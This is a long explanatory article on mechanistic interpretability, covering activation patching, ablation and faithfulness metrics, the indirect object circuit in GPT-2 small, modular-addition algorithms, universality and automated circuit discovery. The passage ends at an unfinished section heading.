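# Reverse-engineering neural network circuits and comparing models

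## What circuits, patching and fine-tuning are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a neural network to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input. Much of the field looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network's computation that each produce one behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 for networks that process images, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to transformers, the design behind most current language models. Researchers have since also used circuits to compare models. Developers usually train an existing model further instead of training a new one for each purpose, and comparing the model's circuits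 before and after might show what the extra training changed.

### From transformer to computation graph

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because the only operation in it is addition and all layers pass their results to later layers through it.

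Two kinds of component do the computing. Attention heads, of which each layer has several working in parallel, move information between positions: in "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at the last word can fetch what earlier layers worked out about the tower. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately, and often seem to supply stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after the last layer as a plain sum:

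stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

A final step converts the total at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. The sum is slightly simplified, because transformers also rescale the stream before each component uses it. Researchers usually treat that rescaling as a fixed factor for a given input.

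The model is easy to draw because each component adds its output to a shared stream. Whatever a head in layer 2 adds is still in the stream at layer 9, unless a component in between has cancelled it, so a component in layer 9 can read it directly. The input to any component is therefore the sum of the embedding and the contributions from each earlier component. Drawing a separate line for each contribution gives the computation graph. In the version used in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote.

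The number of edges in these graphs grows quickly with model size. A toy model with two layers, each with two heads and one MLP block, has eight nodes, including the input and output, and 26 edges (heads in the same layer are not connected to each other). GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve heads, has 11,611 edges by the same count.

A circuit is a sparse part of this graph that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. The most studied one, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences with the name of the indirect object. A circuit lists parts and their connections, but to explain the behaviour, researchers still have to work out what the parts do and find the mechanism, meaning the procedure the model follows to produce the behaviour. Two different lists of edges might carry out the same procedure.

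### Activation patching

Watching which components are active while a model answers a question does not reveal which of them matter to the answer. For that one has to interfere. Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the same model:

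1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The experimenter stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual.

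If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating the third run for every component shows where in the network the difference between the two prompts affects the answer.

The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To compare across prompts, Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

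effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one component closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

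The logit difference is easier to interpret than the probability of "Paris" because components add to logits, while probabilities respond to logits exponentially, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores components that favour all city names equally. However, it can be misleading, because in the example above, a patch that broke the model and left both cities with equal logits would still score 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits as well.

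Patching can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run. This is called noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Scores are therefore interpreted differently in the two experiments. In noising, a score of 0.75 means that corrupting the component removed only a quarter of the effect.

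Denoising and noising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an example. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only if both A and B supply the right signal. Denoising misses both A and B, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. Noising finds both, since corrupting either one breaks the answer. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, restoring either is enough, so denoising finds both. Noising either one alone then changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes an unchanged output in a denoising run to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere. That inference fails in the first case, where restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged even though C needs A's signal.

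The second case occurs in real models, where some attention heads do little until another head fails and then take over part of its function. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect in one measurement. The original head still shows up in a noising experiment, but with less than a third of its real effect.

Patching results also depend on the pair of prompts, because patching can only trace what differs between them. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian shows where the model handles the language. Some early work instead corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in another landmark, testing both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced peaks two to five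 times as high, and a cluster of MLP layers that seemed decisive with noise had much less effect with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, and they recommend swapping.

### Ablation, faithfulness and overlap

Ablation removes a component's contribution, commonly in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, so it is the same as the noising kind of patching.

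The choice of ablation method partly decides what counts as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer whose exact program is known because it was compiled from source code. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries nothing useful except the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation puts identical position information back, so the edge looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys that information and makes the edge look essential. Neither result is wrong, but mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the prompts, so anyone who uses them has chosen not to explain the part that stays constant.

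To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is a logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3, the empty one −1 and the circuit 2.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. Values above 1 are possible and are not good news. Some heads consistently push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the model it is supposed to explain.

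The score is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. Miller and colleagues compared the procedures behind seven well-known studies and found no two alike. The original study of the indirect-object circuit reported a score of 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit by ablating individual edges instead of whole components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent. They also found that averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than taking the percentage of the means.

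Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly. They took pairs of equally large circuits from four automated search methods and checked which circuit in each pair more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's whole distribution over next tokens matched the full model's. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score. On some tasks, this error rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. On one where the model must complete a year with a later one, the error rate among circuits made by editing a published circuit was 4.4 per cent under resample ablation and 53.4 per cent under zero ablation.

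Their explanation is that ablating the surroundings feeds the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive, so a circuit can score well by handling these unusual inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. However, the fresh-prompt test also runs the circuit with its surroundings resampled, so it does not show the circuit in its natural state. The study still establishes that two sensible scores often rank circuits differently, which is a problem for anyone who uses one of them to choose the better circuit.

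Jaccard overlap measures how similar two circuits are. It is the number of edges (or nodes) they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has 40 edges, another has 50, and they share 30, then there are 60 distinct edges and the overlap is 30 / 60 = 0.5.

This measure can give low scores to circuits that overlap substantially. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 of them score 50/150, or a third, and a circuit of 50 edges contained within one of 100 scores 0.5. Two circuits that each contain a random 5 per cent of a large graph's edges would score about 0.026, so even 0.3 can be far above chance. A low score between two models is also hard to interpret without knowing the extraction noise, which is how much the circuits differ when the same method runs repeatedly on the same model and task.

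### Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units that may each do several jobs, so many researchers would rather build circuits from features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or the task, such as "this text is in French". Moving the activations along this direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly, and the length of an activation's projection onto it measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may not be the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal. Some properties also seem to need curved or many-dimensional shapes instead of single directions.

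Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't always use single neurons as units, although that would be more convenient. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons may respond this way because a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap a little. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Overlapping features interfere somewhat with each other when they occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Neurons that respond to unrelated things can also arise in networks that have neurons to spare, so finding them does not prove superposition.

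If features do overlap, researchers use a sparse dictionary to separate them. This is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs an activation from itself and is penalized during training for using too many features at once. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it describes what the block does. A crosscoder uses one shared dictionary for several layers or for two models.

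The resulting features are often easier to name than neurons, but they also depend on how the dictionary was trained. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when the same dictionary is trained again from a different random start. Mueller and colleagues tested how well various units locate the variables a model computes with, and found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

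### Fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model. Fine-tuning is any further training on narrower data or a reward. The main kinds differ in what they reward:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example answers that the developers want the model to imitate.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point.
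- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a person, another model or an automatic test scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can carry out any of these while training far fewer parameters. They freeze the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, learn a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536. A correction with so few parameters can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

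All these methods normally leave the architecture unchanged, so the base and fine-tuned models share one computation graph. Each component in one model, such as the seventh head of layer 10, has an exact counterpart in the other. Researchers can therefore run the same patching experiment in both models, extract a circuit from each and measure the overlap, or move activations from one model into the other. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is even easier, but ordinary fine-tuning shifts nearly every weight slightly, and billions of small differences don't by themselves explain how the computation changed.

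A base model might answer a question about picking locks while its fine-tuned version declines. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the influence of components that could already recognise such requests, or it may have created a new pathway. Finding different edges in the circuits extracted from the two models would not show which happened, because either change could produce them, and so could noise in the extraction method.

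## The case for reverse engineering: circuits traced by hand

The researchers who founded the study of circuits would start with one model and work out by hand the mechanism behind a behaviour, rather than start by comparing two models' lists of edges. They would ask how another model differs only after that, when they would know which changes matter.

Researchers often compare reverse engineering a neural network to decompiling a program. A compiler turns source code into machine code, which a computer can run but few people can read, and a decompiler tries to recover something like the source. Training also produces something a computer can run, the weights, but nobody wrote source code for them, so whether there is a readable program to recover is an empirical question.

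### Three claims about neural networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, bet that there is one. They made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand those too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

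They called the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its neurons detects cars because its weights make it respond to windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. A larger circuit recognises dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later layer joins them in neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

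But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weights between them represent 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and regarded neurons with several meanings as a major obstacle. Much of the later work on transformers avoids the problem by using whole attention heads as units, which is a retreat from the first claim.

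The third claim matters most for comparing models, but it had the least evidence. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four families of image networks. They wrote that if the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year", which has not happened.

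### What counts as success

An account of a circuit has to predict more than the model's outputs, since many procedures can produce the same outputs. Olah and colleagues proposed the stricter standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The researchers applied seven tests to the curve detectors. Some covered the detectors' behaviour. For example, as they rotated an image of a curve, one detector's response gradually faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Other tests covered the weights that build the detectors and the later neurons that use them. In the most demanding test, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. The researchers did not understand the many smaller weights,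 though, and could not rule out that something other than curves occasionally activates the detectors.

This rigour limits the scope of the findings. A statement about curve detectors is far from a statement about what a model will do in use, and the programme rests on the hope that large statements can be broken down into small ones. The founders' comparison with cell biology has lasted. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and want a theory of training to be its physics.

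### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, brought the approach to a language model, GPT-2 small. Their example sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model is good at this. Over 100,000 such sentences it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure would do the job:

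1. Find the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs twice: John.
3. Output the one that is left: Mary.

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together seem to carry out this procedure. They traced the heads backwards from the output using path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, while path patching changes it only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from the head to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. The replacement activations came from the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

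Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that act directly on the logits. Three heads in the late layers clearly favoured the right answer. At the last word of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name mover heads. To test the copying, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads do the reverse and push down the name they attend to. It is unclear why a model would learn this, but the researchers speculate that it hedges the prediction and so limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

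Four heads in the middle layers, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), lead the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than "John" by suppressing the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching into the name movers' queries. A head computes a query at its own position, and where it attends depends on how well that query matches the key at each earlier position. When the researchers patched all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, which indicate the name and the position to avoid. The researchers separated these signals with prompts that kept one and inverted the other, and found that position had the larger effect.

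The S-inhibition heads themselves attend to the second "John", so other heads must already have recorded there that the name is a repeat. Two kinds of head do this:

- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" straight back to the first.
- Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", here "went". Researchers already knew these heads for continuing repeated sequences: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A comes round again. They depend on previous token heads, which note at each position what the preceding word was.

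In this circuit, the induction heads help signal the position of the earlier "John", a role nobody had seen them play before. The researchers checked this by patching in the outputs of both kinds of head from other sentences. Changing the position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect, so the heads pass on the name's position and hardly anything about the name itself.

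### Backup heads and other gaps

To make sure they had not missed any copying heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight heads with the largest effect "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of these resemble the name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity, but they did not test this.

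Such compensation makes ablation understate what a head normally contributes, which complicates comparisons between models. Ablating the same head in a base model and its fine-tuned version could cause the same small drop in both, even if the head is unimportant in one and important in the other, where backup heads take over its role.

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness as well as faithfulness, because a circuit can score high on faithfulness and still leave out part of the mechanism. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them, either one alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one would miss half of the mechanism. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random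 or a whole class at a time, but failed when they searched for the most damaging set to remove. That set produced a gap of 3.09 in logit difference between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

The account did make a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. The researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" between the opening clause and "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" a third time instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause the errors. This evidence is decent but not decisive. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found such inputs without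 knowing the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads responded to the extra "Mary" in a way their account does not cover.

The MLP blocks are a larger gap in the explanation. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour, and the researchers left their role for later work. Others have since proposed rival circuits for the same task, but it is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used it in 2026 because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

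### Modular addition

The most complete reverse engineering concerns a much smaller problem, modular addition. This is addition that wraps round, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began to get the others right too, a phenomenon called grokking.

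The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that each input a becomes the angle wa on a circle. The network then works in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, as in the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
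3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, using cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The logit for c is a weighted sum of these last terms over a few values of k:

logit(c) ≈ sum over k of α × cos(w(a + b − c))

where α is a separate constant for each k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

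A single frequency k barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Only the correct answer gets a high total when the scores from several frequencies are added. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

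They supported this reading with better evidence than most claims about language models have. The weights from the MLP block to the logits consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits, and replacing the actual logits with the formula's values slightly improved the network's predictions. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others improved it a little.

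Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers track how it formed. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network first memorised answers, then built the trigonometric circuit alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers, which is when the jump occurred. Comparing two mid-training snapshots by accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

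### The same answers by different routes

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can add correctly in different ways, which is a reason to compare their mechanisms as well as their behaviour. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed so that the network always weighted both numbers equally. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy.

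The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the method just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It has to multiply quantities derived from a and b, and attention makes this possible. The others seemed to use a method they named the Pizza. It places a and b on the circle and takes the midpoint between them. For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint. This takes absolute values and no multiplication, which suits an MLP block. The two methods give different logits for each frequency:

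Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm's answer less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and the errors depended on a − b as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the reduced network's logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

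They also found that gradually turning up attention could switch networks from one method to the other, and that wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to mix the methods, and most of the one-layer networks in these experiments did not arrange the numbers in circles.

This is the strongest argument for comparing mechanisms as well as behaviour. The two kinds of network would score the same on any test of accuracy, yet they respond differently to the same intervention. Fine-tuning might also change a model's mechanism without changing its scores, or change its scores without changing the mechanism.

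### One algorithm after all?

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder allows several numbers but only 10 fits both.

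According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do this approximately. A neuron with a given frequency responds to a set of candidate answers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies narrows the candidates to one. This works even for a prime such as 59, where the exact theorem offers no way to split the problem. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as it did in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs. They compare the networks to two implementations of the same search algorithm, one using a linked list and the other a queue, which compile to different code.

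In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons, grouped by frequency. These inputs should have formed a circle in the Clock network, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again almost indistinguishable by this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

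That is a serious problem for the Clock as a description of how these networks combine their inputs, but less of one for the trigonometric formula for the logits, which McCracken and colleagues still use for the deeper layers of transformers. The published networks still differ in how strongly their logits depend on a − b, which affects where each will fail if damaged. This gives us reason to treat them as different when predicting such failures, though we can treat them as the same when we want an explanation that carries over from one network to the next.

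Earlier checks had not ruled out this kind of revision. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed what the Pizza's MLP block does by listing its outputs for every possible input, which treats the block as a black box and doesn't explain how it works.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication multiply by adding exponents. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The networks had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition, because the analysis took the numbers in their usual order. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the networks' features use only a few frequencies.

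### Do circuits recur?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the third founding claim on a family of related tasks. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that combine according to fixed rules. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where the network has to work out which single reordering equals two done in succession. The paper proposed a general algorithm that represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads off the answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to the trigonometric method.

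Chughtai and colleagues examined two architectures on seven groups, with four training runs each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm, though the details varied. Several sets of matrices can represent the same group, and in 50 runs on the reorderings of five objects, the networks learned different sets and different numbers of them, although only the random start differed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles, and against strong universality, in which networks share features and circuits.

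Even the weak version was soon challenged. McCracken and colleagues recount that in 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different algorithm, based on sorting the operations into subsets. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account with ablations and close numerical fits, so careful work by hand can evidently still leave the algorithm in dispute. Periodic features, however, keep appearing in modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them, along with the trigonometric identities, in a model that gives its answers as images.

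Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in language models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on 300 billion tokens, with 154 snapshots of each model saved during training. They extracted circuits for four simple tasks, including the indirect object task, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of heads appeared after similar amounts of training regardless of model size. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, just before or as the models learned to pick the right name.

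However, an individual head could perform a function at one point in training and later perform it weakly or not at all, while the model's performance held up. For the indirect object task, Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stayed the same as heads changed. Larger models needed more components, and a circuit's size could fluctuate even when its algorithm stayed the same. Heads that suppress a name hurt performance in GPT-2 small, because they act on the correct name, but help in Pythia, where they act on the wrong one.

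If ordinary pretraining can move a function from one head to another without changing the algorithm, low overlap between the heads used by a base model and its fine-tuned version does not by itself indicate a new mechanism. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, however, and all four of their tasks were easy enough for small models to learn.

### What it costs

Tracing circuits by hand is slow. Olah and colleagues described thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in a single image network. Wang and colleagues' account of a circuit in a language model, which they believed was the largest of its kind, covers one sentence pattern built from 15 templates. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

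The models were small as well. The network in the modular addition work had one layer, and GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads acting directly on the logits, but some of these did not attend to either name. Researchers also chose easy tasks because a person could guess a plausible algorithm for them in advance, which nobody can do for most of what a language model does.

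Whether tracing circuits by hand is worth the effort depends on how far the results carry over to other models. Chughtai and colleagues argued that if circuits do not recur, researchers should move on to more automated methods that can be applied directly to the models people care about. So far, researchers have needed both approaches. Tigges and colleagues needed an automatic method to pick out the circuits' edges in so many snapshots, but they relied on roles that earlier researchers had worked out by hand to tell what the heads were doing.

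## Automated circuit discovery and the dispute over units

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments, in which researchers use each result to choose the next experiment. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that most such studies follow the same three steps. Researchers first pick a behaviour, prompts that bring it out, and a score that measures it. They then decide how finely to divide the model. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour does not need. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm to automate this third step.

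Faster algorithms have followed, but they all leave the second step, choosing the circuit's units, to the researcher, and researchers disagree about which units to use. Some build circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks, and others from learned features. Since October 2026, a group at the startup Goodfire has argued that ordinary neurons were adequate units all along.

### Removing edges one at a time

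The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole computation graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the component nearest the output and pick one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what that edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's. If removing the edge increased this distance by less than a threshold τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
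4. Repeat for the component's other edges, then move to the next component.

The distance is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand. (This graph has more edges than the 11,611 counted earlier because it gives each head separate inputs for queries, keys and values.) ACDC beat two older methods on three of five tasks with known circuits.

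ACDC is greedy, meaning that it evaluates each edge in light of the removals it has already made. If two edges carry the same signal and the model needs only one, ACDC drops whichever it tests first, because removing that edge does no harm, and keeps the other, which then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. The best choice of score also varied by task, so researchers still had to use judgement. ACDC also takes a lot of compute, since it needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests.

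### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of those runs by estimating what patching would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights. It gives the gradient of a score L, which is the rate at which L would change if an activation moved very slightly. The estimated effect of corrupting an edge is

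EAP score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of L in the clean run

The activations and the gradient are vectors, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If corruption changes one entry from 2 to 5 and the gradient there is −0.4, that entry contributes 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 to the score. EAP computes the score for every edge, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps the top k.

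Edge attribution patching needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, however many edges the graph has. A component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a small change to that input has the same effect whichever edge it comes through. The same gradient can therefore be used for every edge into that component.

Syed and colleagues checked EAP against hand-traced circuits on three tasks, and it did better than ACDC on two of them. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs, and does so poorly. In a model that completes Python documentation, which was small enough for them to patch every edge, EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. EAP may still score well because it only has to rank edges, and because the hand-traced circuits used to judge it are, as Syed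 and colleagues concede, imperfect. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

EAP also can't use the KL divergence from the clean run's predictions as its metric. On the clean run, that divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score 0. Syed and colleagues instead used metrics such as the logit difference.

### Why averaging the gradients helps

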